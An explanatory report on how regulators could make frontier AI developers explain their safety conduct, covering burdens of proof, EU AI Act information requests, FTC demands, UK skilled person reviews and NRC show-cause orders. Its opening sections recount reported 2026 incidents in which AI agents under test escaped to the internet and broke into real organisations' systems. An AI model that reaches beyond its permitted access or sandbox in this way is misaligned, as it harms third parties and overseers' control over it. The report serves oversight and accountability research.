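# Regulatory powers that make AI developers explain their safety conduct

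## Burdens of proof and why they matter for AI developers

In law, a burden of proof settles who has to bring evidence on a disputed point, and who loses if the evidence leaves the decision-maker unsure. When a regulator accuses a company of breaking a safety rule, the burden usually lies with the regulator. Its staff have to find the breach and prove it, and until they do, the company need not justify itself. Some regulatory powers reverse that order. With a request for information, a regulator can demand documents or answers without alleging any breach. With a show-cause order, it names a measure that it means to take and requires the company to say why it should not. Other rules presume against a company until it answers. Regulators in fields such as nuclear power, telecoms, chemicals and finance have worked with powers of this sort, and the same powers could apply to frontier developers,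 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. (Each law sets its own cut-off for which companies those are.)

The argument for using such powers on AI starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than regulators do. A frontier developer holds its models' training records, the results of its internal tests and the logs of what the models did during those tests. A regulator sees only what the developer publishes and what victims, journalists or employees happen to report. Much of what matters for safety also happens before a model has any customers, so there may be no user outside the company who could complain.

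### What outsiders could know in 2026

Two episodes show how wide the gap can be. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. The agents were OpenAI's, and they were in the middle of an internal cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's later timeline, an internal team noticed agents breaking the rules by reaching the internet around 26 May, and on 27 June on-call staff investigated a monitoring alert and let the test continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their test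 on 20 July, OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day, and the company described the May and June warnings in a technical report on 26 August. The July announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July and within a day had found three test incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. They notified the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two victims they managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

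A regulator that had to prove a breach before it could ask questions would have had little evidence on 16 July. The best-informed outsider was the victim, whose staff had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and still could not name the developer. They might have identified OpenAI on their own, since their investigation had turned up the host name of an OpenAI system. But the warnings of May and June were in OpenAI's internal records, and a regulator would need those to judge whether the company had been careless. In the Anthropic incidents, the two victims knew of nothing to investigate.

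Anthropic did not know what its own records contained either. Its July search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a set of transcripts in which the model had also had internet access. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found the omission and then a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported in September that it had widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

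In the same report, the company withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (whether a model has the aims and restraint its developer intends), because Claude kept stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, staff concluded that Claude's reasoning leaned towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that they should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written. An explanation that a company gives quickly and, as far as anyone can tell, in good faith can still be wrong. The missing transcripts also came to light only because of the prospect of an outside reader. This is a single case, which the company volunteered, but it is some evidence that outside accountability affects what a company learns about its own conduct.

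Outside reviewers narrow the gap, but the developer sets the terms of their review. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings of May and June. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, as it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

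By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and the rest in August. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, but it named no penalty for companies that fail to do so (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). In the same statement, officials relayed Anthropic's own assurance that the activity had stopped (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). The task force then put a senior defence official in charge of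 designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, most previously unknown to the public, according to the business publication Inc. Russia. That is an allegation, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. But if the count is even roughly right, four months of press coverage and voluntary reports had revealed only a small part of what happened. Two weeks after the suit, Fischer and Presta (2026) could still write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

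### Explaining, producing, persuading

A burden of explanation is a duty to give a reasoned account of one's conduct, with evidence, when a regulator asks, and to bear some consequence if the account fails. "Explanation" here means a company justifying what its people did, whereas in AI research it often means working out why a model gave a particular output. OpenAI could fully explain why its on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, what they knew, and who could have overruled them, even if nobody understood the inner workings of the model. The two meanings overlap when a company defends itself by citing what its model believed, as Anthropic did in July.

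Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence on a point for the decision-maker to consider it. A party that fails to do so loses the point before the evidence is weighed. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the decision-maker remains unconvinced after weighing the evidence. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. In most American civil cases the standard is "more likely than not". Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and some civil matters require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the two.

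Who carries the burden of persuasion affects the result in more cases when the standard of proof is higher. Suppose that a decision-maker, after hearing all the evidence, puts the probability that the developer complied at p, and that the standard of proof is s. If the regulator carries the burden, the developer loses only when 1 − p is greater than s. If the developer carries it, the developer loses unless p is greater than s. The choice therefore changes the result only when p is between 1 − s and s. If s is 0.5, that happens only when p is exactly 0.5, which must be rare. If s is 0.75, it happens whenever p is from 0.25 to 0.75.

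This arithmetic makes the burden of persuasion look like a technicality under the ordinary civil standard because it takes the evidence as fixed. In practice, the side that carries the burden has to look for evidence. A developer that has the logs but doesn't carry the burden has every reason not to produce them, leaving p to depend on whatever limited evidence the regulator has.

How much shifting the burden of proof can achieve depends on why the evidence is missing. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) considers people who sue after an AI system injures them, using cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education as examples. Claimants must prove that somebody was careless under fault-based liability, or that a defect caused the damage under product liability. Opaque and unpredictable systems make both hard to prove, and the remedies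 the paper lists include reversing the burden of proof and rebuttable presumptions (conclusions that the law draws from a stated fact until the other side disproves them). But the paper also argues that an expert would face technical difficulties even if the defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs.

The paper is about private claims for damage and predates the agents of 2026, but its point also applies to regulators. Moving the burden of proof to the company can bring out records that the company holds, but if nobody knows why a system behaved as it did, the move creates no knowledge and only changes who bears the loss. Whether a company ran the tests it promised to run is nearly always a matter of records.

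### Two employment cases

Employment law has dealt with much the same problem, since an employer knows why it rejected an applicant and the applicant can usually only guess. In 1964 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas let go of Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, in a round of layoffs. He protested that the company's practices were racist and joined a "stall-in" in which protesters stopped their cars on the roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied, and it rejected him, citing the protest.

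In McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973), the US Supreme Court set out a sequence for job discrimination cases. The worker must first show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, that the employer rejected him, and that the employer kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then state a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for rejecting him. The worker can then try to show that this reason is a pretext.

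This left some doubt about how much the employer had to show. In Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine (1981), a lower court had required a state agency to prove that it had lawful reasons for dismissing Joyce Burdine, and that the people it hired or promoted were better qualified than she was. The Supreme Court held that this was too much to require. The employer carries only a burden of production, which means it must present admissible evidence of a reason, clear enough for the worker to contest. A lawyer's argument is not enough, but the employer need not convince the court that the reason was true. Once the court has accepted the worker's opening case, an employer that offers no such evidence loses. If the employer does offer it, the worker must still persuade the court that discrimination took place, and a court left in doubt must rule for the employer.

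The European Court of Justice went further in the Danfoss case (1989). Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for things like flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew what they earned, but not how the criteria had affected it. Their union showed that in a sizeable group of workers, the men earned on average almost seven per cent more than the women. An individual woman could prove little more than that, because she could not tell which supplement accounted for the difference or why hers was smaller.

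The Court held that an employer must prove its pay practice does not discriminate when the pay system totally lacks transparency and a female worker shows a difference in average pay over a relatively large number of employees. Otherwise, it reasoned, workers would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay.

When an employer gives a plausible reason and the evidence for and against it is evenly balanced, the employer wins under the American rule in Burdine, but Danfoss would lose because it had to explain how its pay system worked and prove that the system did not discriminate. The heavier burden is easier to accept because the employer created the opacity and could end it at any time.

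That reasoning fits some kinds of AI opacity better than others. A developer decides which tests to log and who signs off on a new model, so a missing test record looks much like an unexplained pay supplement. It did not choose in the same sense to make neural networks hard to interpret. Even in Danfoss, opacity alone was not enough to shift the burden of proof, because the worker's side had to produce figures first.

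### The ordinary American rule

For US federal agencies, the starting point is section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how they make rules and decide cases. In formal hearings, the section places the burden of proof on the proponent of a rule or order unless a statute provides otherwise, but it does not define "burden of proof". In Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries (1994), the Supreme Court majority held that the term means the burden of persuasion. The Court therefore struck down the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which awarded benefits to coal miners with black lung disease claims when the evidence was evenly balanced. Under the ruling, a miner who seeks an order granting benefits loses in that situation.

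Under section 556(d), the party seeking an order is its proponent and carries the burden of persuasion. An agency that wants to stop a developer from using a model therefore carries that burden. If Congress instead required a licence before anyone could use such a model, the developer would be seeking the order and would carry the burden. Congress can also shift the burden directly, because section 556(d) allows other statutes to override it. An agency cannot shift it by its own rule in a hearing that the section governs. However, Greenwich Collieries does not forbid an agency to make a company produce evidence, and agencies do much of their work without formal hearings, so section 556(d) does not apply to that work.

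### An invented example

Suppose a frontier developer has published a safety policy promising to test every new model before any internal use. An employee's report and computing records suggest that staff have been using a new model for eight weeks. There is no test report. Suppose also that breaking the policy breaks the law, though this depends on the jurisdiction.

These facts have several possible explanations. Staff may have skipped the tests, or run them and filed the results somewhere the employee never looked. The "new" model may be an old one with a little further training, which the policy might not cover. The eight weeks of computing may also have been the tests themselves. The developer's managers could probably find out which explanation is right in an afternoon, but the regulator cannot. What the developer has to do about that depends on the burden it carries.

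| Burden on the developer | What it must do | If it says nothing | If the evidence comes out level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The regulator must prove the breach from what it has | The developer wins |
| Explanation | Account for the eight weeks, with reasons and evidence | It faces whatever consequence the law sets for failing to answer | The regulator has not proved a breach, but may still find the account inadequate |
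| Production | Put in some evidence, such as a dated test log, that the tests came first | It loses the point | The developer wins |
| Persuasion | Convince the decision-maker that the tests came first | It loses the point | It loses the point |

The developer might reply with a sworn statement from its head of safety that the team ran the tests in the week before staff began to use the model, that the results were fine, and that nobody wrote a report. This would probably satisfy a burden of production, and the regulator would then have to rebut it. It would probably not satisfy a burden of persuasion without supporting logs, since a decision-maker might well wonder why a company with a testing policy kept no record of its testing. Its adequacy as an explanation is harder to judge, because it gives an account and some evidence but leaves out why nobody wrote a report, which may be what the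 regulator most wants to know.

A developer meets a burden of explanation if it admits that staff skipped safety tests because they thought the model was too similar to its predecessor to need them, and hands over the messages in which they decided this. But the admission and the messages may also give the regulator proof of a breach.

In all these versions, the dispute is over whether the tests took place before the eight weeks began, which the company's records should settle. A rule requiring the developer to prove the model safe would be much harder to meet, because nobody yet knows what would conclusively prove this.

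## Demands for information that make no accusation

The mildest of these powers is the request for information, which a company must answer even though nobody has accused it of anything. In the hypothetical case of the untested model, the regulator could ask for every test log from the eight weeks without first forming a view on whether staff had skipped the tests. The regulator would still have to prove any breach, but it would have the developer's records to work from.

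### The European sequence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "providers", the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and began doing so on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

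Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information needed to assess its compliance with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

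A provider that ignores a request, or answers it falsely or incompletely, risks a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the safety duties themselves, though the Commission must fit each fine to the gravity of the offence. Under EU competition law, by contrast, the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of turnover for taking part in a cartel, but only up to 1 per cent for misleading investigators about it. Under those rules, a company with a serious breach to hide might think the smaller fine worth risking.

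The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake made with due care does not expose the provider to a fine. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and lets it see the documents that the findings mention. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The provider therefore has to answer questions but does not have to prove that it complied with the Act.

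It is less clear whether a provider can safely ignore a first request. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for answering falsely. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. A law-firm overview on Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Article 91 does not make this distinction. It requires the provider to "supply the information requested", and Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a request under Article 91.

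Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said beforehand that answering would become mandatory in August 2026, Agence Europe reported. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission follows an unanswered request with a new one and can impose a fine only after that. Most likely, the duty to answer applies from the first letter and the Commission chooses to give companies a second chance. A company that ignored a letter headed "simple request" could still argue in court that it had no duty to answer.

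If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can examine the model under Article 92, after consulting the board on which the member states sit. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, even if it has not asked the provider any questions. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may demand the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may ask for everything the company's own employees can access. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the Commission's testers do, since the provider could use the logs to learn which tests the Commission runs and prepare its models for them.

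Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider take steps to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after it has carried out an evaluation that gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern", so a worrying answer to a letter is not enough. Yet it may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the only condition the article sets for this most drastic measure is that it be "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses a requested measure risks a fine. If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

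Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. In urgent cases, it can also provisionally keep a model off the market if an initial examination suggests an infringement.

### The first requests, August to November 2026

The Commission had already been questioning companies informally for a year. It calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and a first tool of choice in its guidance *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News as *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). One official left open whether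 the Commission would follow up "more formally".

The Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. The law-firm overview on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, cites a Commission statement of 1 September for the figure of more than 30 companies, but a spokesman had already given that figure on 26 August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

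The letters covered safety and copyright. On safety, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

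The number of companies that received the safety questions is unclear. Euractiv and the Mondaq overview report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, gave that figure for the copyright and safety questions together. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but that not all providers had, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. Regnier would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

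In October the press reported what looked like a second round. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the requests, that these concerned the summer's break-ins, and that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico went further and called the matter an investigation.

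But Virkkunen had described those subjects to Euractiv in August, and she later mentioned only one earlier round of requests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she told journalists in Lisbon in November that the largest companies had answered an initial request about outside testing and monitoring, and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She said the office had not sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents until Friday 6 November. There may have been a separate October letter, but it seems more likely that the October reports named two recipients of the August requests.

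In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe, and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

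This makes it hard to say what a complete answer would be. If Anthropic had answered a formal request with its July count of three incidents, the answer would have been incomplete, because its search had missed a fourth. The Commission's power to fine the company would then have depended on whether the search was negligent, and so on how the company keeps and searches its records. A formal request gives a company a reason to search more carefully than it would for a blog post.

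By early December the only known result was the replies, which the AI Office was analysing. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that requests were the usual first action and that the Commission could also open investigations.

### Models still under test

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the break-ins happened during internal tests and that legal experts were questioning by September how far the Act's powers reach. Their doubt has a clear basis in Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market. If a company has never released the model that escaped, it can argue that it was not yet the model's provider and that the duties in Articles 53 and 55 did not apply.

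A Commission official replied, in remarks Punto Informatico quotes in Italian, that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase. The official added that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The reply makes practical sense, since tests are usually exempted because they affect nobody outside the company. The Act's text supports it less clearly. The question under the Act is whether the company has placed the model on the market, which ordinarily means supplying it to others for use, and a company whose model breaks into someone else's servers has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2(8) helps the Commission somewhat, because its exclusion for testing does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But the Act's definition of that phrase is written for planned trials of AI systems, so an accidental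 escape fits it badly. A court could reasonably decline to uphold a fine on this basis.

The Commission has better arguments for some duties than for others. Under its guidance, providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Punto Informatico notes, which commits them to reducing risks and reporting incidents.

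The dispute may matter less for information requests than for fines. Both companies sell other models in Europe, and the staff and security practices that failed in a test may also protect those models. Article 91 requires only that the information be necessary for assessing compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore ask about an escaped test model to judge how the company manages risk in its released models, even if it could not fine the company for the escape. The August questions about security and monitoring can be justified by the released models alone. The November questions are more open to the objection because they concern the incidents directly.

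### Civil investigative demands in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. It used civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to say more about the inquiry.

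All that is known about the subpoenas' contents comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Axios. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Break-ins prompted the inquiry, but marketing materials are relevant because the FTC has no general mandate over AI safety and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. One promising line of inquiry is therefore whether the companies made false claims to customers about their safeguards. The FTC would find it harder to act against a developer that had been careless but had promised nothing, although it could still try to show that the developer's conduct was unfair.

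The same source said that the FTC plans to seek testimony from top executives at both companies. The executives would testify to the agency's investigators, although CBS News reported that they would testify to Congress. The FTC also plans to send demands to third parties, which neither account names. METR, an evaluation organisation, would be an obvious candidate because it has studied incidents at both companies and may hold records that the developers have not published. However, developers share confidential material with evaluators voluntarily, and they may share less if they expect it to reach the FTC.

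A civil investigative demand comes closer to an accusation than a request under Article 91 does, because by statute it must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law that the conduct may have broken. The FTC issues the demand before making any finding, to learn whether there is a case. Its commissioners must vote separately to issue a complaint or sue. In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand about false statements by ChatGPT and the handling of personal data, and no public charge followed in the next two years.

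A recipient that objects must first discuss its objections with FTC staff. It can then petition the commissioners to quash or narrow the demand, usually within 20 days of receiving it. The petition normally becomes public, which may deter a company that wants to keep the inquiry quiet. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC cannot fine it and must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts usually grant these requests, but the company is in contempt only if it then disobeys the court's order. An American company with good lawyers can therefore use the enforcement stage to delay producing anything. In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider for not answering, and the provider has to challenge the fine in court afterwards.

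Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, the FTC can also order companies to file special reports for a general study without suspecting a violation. In January 2024 it used this power to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their large partners and investors about the deals between them, and its staff published a report a year later. If officials mainly want to know how often models break out of tests across the industry, a 6(b) study would be more suitable than an investigation of two companies.

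### The British skilled person review

Written questions are of limited use to a regulator whose staff cannot judge the answers. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives British financial regulators another option. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority can each require a bank, insurer or other financial firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm, on any matter about which the regulator could have demanded information. The European and American powers described above give AI regulators no equivalent.

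The regulator sets the questions and must nominate or approve the expert. The firm then usually hires and pays the expert. Since 2013 the regulator has also been able to appoint the expert itself and charge the firm. The expert reports to both the regulator and the firm. Anyone who has provided services to the firm on the matter, such as an auditor, must give the expert reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so.

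The regulators can commission a review without suspecting a breach. They use reviews to diagnose, monitor or prevent a problem, or to check that a firm has repaired the damage. They commission dozens in a typical year. A narrow review may cost a firm tens of thousands of pounds and a large one several million, even if the firm has done nothing wrong.

One of the best-known reviews concerned the Global Restructuring Group, a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland that handled business customers in difficulty. Some customers alleged that the unit had pushed viable companies towards ruin for the bank's profit. In 2014, the consulting firm Promontory began examining the unit for the FCA, at the bank's expense. In its final report in 2016, Promontory found that inappropriate treatment of customers was widespread and in some respects systematic, but it did not uphold the most serious allegations. The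 FCA at first published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. That year, the FCA concluded that it could not discipline the unit's senior managers, largely because most of the business lending lay outside its regulatory powers.

Such a review would be useful for overseeing AI developers because the regulator chooses its scope. Under a power like section 166, a regulator could have extended METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack back to the warnings of May and June. Outside experts under the EU's Article 92 evaluate a model, whereas a skilled person can examine what managers knew and why they acted as they did.

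The weak point is the experts' independence. A consultancy that hopes for more work from an industry has reason to be lenient, and few people understand frontier models. The EU's implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This check is sensible, but applying it strictly could rule out many of the evaluators who know these models best.

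### Records and reasons

All three powers make a company hand over records, but they do not necessarily make it justify its choices. Suppose the AI Office asks OpenAI for the monitoring alert of 27 June and the messages that on-call staff exchanged about it. OpenAI complies by handing them over. If the office also asks why staff let the test continue, OpenAI complies by reporting their reasons truthfully and in full, even if the reasons are poor. For instance, staff may have assumed that the alert was a false alarm and gone back to other work. Reporting this would still satisfy the request, because Article 101 penalises only answers that are missing, incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

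FTC investigators who question an executive under oath can press harder, because they can follow up a vague answer immediately and compare it with the documents. But the executive, too, meets the demand by telling the truth. A skilled person goes further and judges whether the reasons were good, though it is up to the regulator to act on that judgement, if it has the power.

Virkkunen has said publicly that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch. Suppose a developer had published such a warning and released the model anyway. With a request for information, the Commission could obtain the risk assessment, the minutes of the meeting that approved the release and the names of those who attended, and it could ask why they approved it. To make the developer give a convincing reason, it would need a power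 under which an unconvincing one has consequences for the developer.

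## Show-cause orders

In a show-cause order, a regulator proposes a measure, such as suspending a licence or banning a product, and tells the company to give reasons against it. If the company stays silent or gives poor reasons, the regulator can go ahead, although under many statutes it must first win a hearing.

### The parts of the order

The regulator begins a show-cause order with the facts it relies on. These may amount to a breach of the law, but under some statutes a danger is enough. It then describes the measure it proposes, precisely enough for the company to argue against it. The regulator always asks some form of "why should we not do this?" and often adds more specific questions. It also sets a deadline, commonly 20 or 30 days, and tells the company whether it can ask for a hearing and what will happen if it does not reply.

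Failing to respond to a regulator has more serious consequences under some rules than under others. When the FTC proposes to change an order that already binds a company, it may treat the company's failure to answer within 30 days as consent to the change. If a reactor operator ignores a demand for information from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the NRC may start proceedings, but it still has to issue an order and defend it.

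Other instruments share some of these parts:

| Instrument | What the regulator states | What the company must do | If the company does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | The records or testimony it wants, and the subject of its inquiry | Hand over the records or testify | A court can order it to comply |
| Notice of violation | The rule that it believes the company broke | Usually admit or deny the breach and describe its repairs | The regulator may impose a penalty or move on to an order |
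| Show-cause order | The facts, and the measure it proposes | Give reasons against the measure | The measure takes effect, or the regulator opens proceedings to impose it |
| Licence application | Nothing at first, because the company makes the first move | Show that it meets the conditions | It has no permission to operate |

Who carries the burden of persuasion after a company answers a show-cause order depends on the statute, although the name suggests that the company does. Section 312 of the Communications Act, which covers revoking radio and television station licences, puts the burdens of producing evidence and of persuasion on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In an NRC enforcement hearing, the agency's staff normally carry the burden because they are the order's proponents. Under US pesticide law, by contrast, if the Environmental Protection Agency moves to cancel a pesticide's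 registration and presents enough evidence of risk, the manufacturer has to persuade the agency that the product should stay on the market.

A show-cause order makes the company commit to a version of events, often under oath, before any hearing, even where the regulator keeps the burden of persuasion.

### The nuclear ladder

The NRC, which licenses civil power reactors in the United States, has three increasingly severe ways to make an operator explain itself. The mildest is a letter under section 50.54(f) of its rules, which the operator must answer in writing and on oath so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC does not have to allege anything in the letter, but it must justify the burden on the operator. eCFR's *§ 53.1580 Information requests*, the parallel rule for a newer type of reactor licence, requires staff to prepare their reasons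 before they send a request, unless they are only checking compliance with the plant's existing requirements.

If the answers worry the staff, they can send a demand for information under section 2.204. According to eCFR's *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order*, the demand must allege a violation or describe "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that the staff consider sufficient grounds for issuing it. The operator normally has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation under oath. The staff use the answer to decide whether to take further action.

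The most severe is an order under section 2.202, by which the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence. It too can rest on potentially hazardous conditions, so the agency can close a reactor even if its operator has broken no rule. The operator must explain under oath why the agency should not have issued the order, and can ask for a hearing.

The NRC can make an order effective immediately if safety requires it or if the violation was wilful. An operator that challenges the immediate effect has the burden of producing evidence that the agency acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff then have the burden of persuading the presiding officer that they had adequate evidence.

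Until 1991 the NRC often used a single show-cause order to propose a measure, demand reasons and offer a hearing. Under two earlier NRC decisions, the right to a hearing began when the agency asked for reasons, so a question alone could lead to something like a trial. *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*, by the agency's secretary, Samuel Chilk (1990), records the commissioners' decision to overrule those rulings and limit the right to a hearing to orders that compelled an operator to do something. The commissioners also wanted staff to stop calling demands for reasons "orders", in case anyone thought the old rights still applied.

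The older form still applies to nuclear export and import licences. Under the NRC's *§ 110.62 Order to show cause*, the agency states the alleged violation and the action it proposes, and the licensee has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. The NRC can skip this step and revoke the licence if the violation was wilful or safety requires it, according to FindLaw's *§ 10.110.62 Order to show cause*.

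Lawmakers who wanted to copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) escalating powers for AI would have to change the demand for information. Section 2.204 obliges only licensees to answer, while anyone else may decline and give reasons. Frontier developers in the United States do not need a licence to train or release a model, so the statute would have to impose the duty to answer directly. Section 2.202 would need less adaptation, because anyone within the NRC's jurisdiction must answer an order.

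### Davis-Besse

The NRC came close to using its full series of escalating powers at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio run by the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. The reactor's steel lid is about six inches thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through it to guide the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four other reactors. The NRC worried most about cracks that ran around a nozzle instead of along it, because if one went all the way round, pressure could throw the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling water escape.

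On 3 August 2001, the NRC sent questions under section 50.54(f) to the operators of all 69 working reactors of this type. *Bulletin 2001-01* (NRC, 2001) asked what leaks and cracks the operators had found, what they had inspected and repaired, and why they believed their future inspections would satisfy the rules. They had 30 days to answer, and any that could not had to propose an alternative and justify it. The NRC recommended that operators inspect the 12 reactors at highest risk by 31 December. An operator that planned to inspect later had to explain why its reactor would remain within the rules until the inspection.

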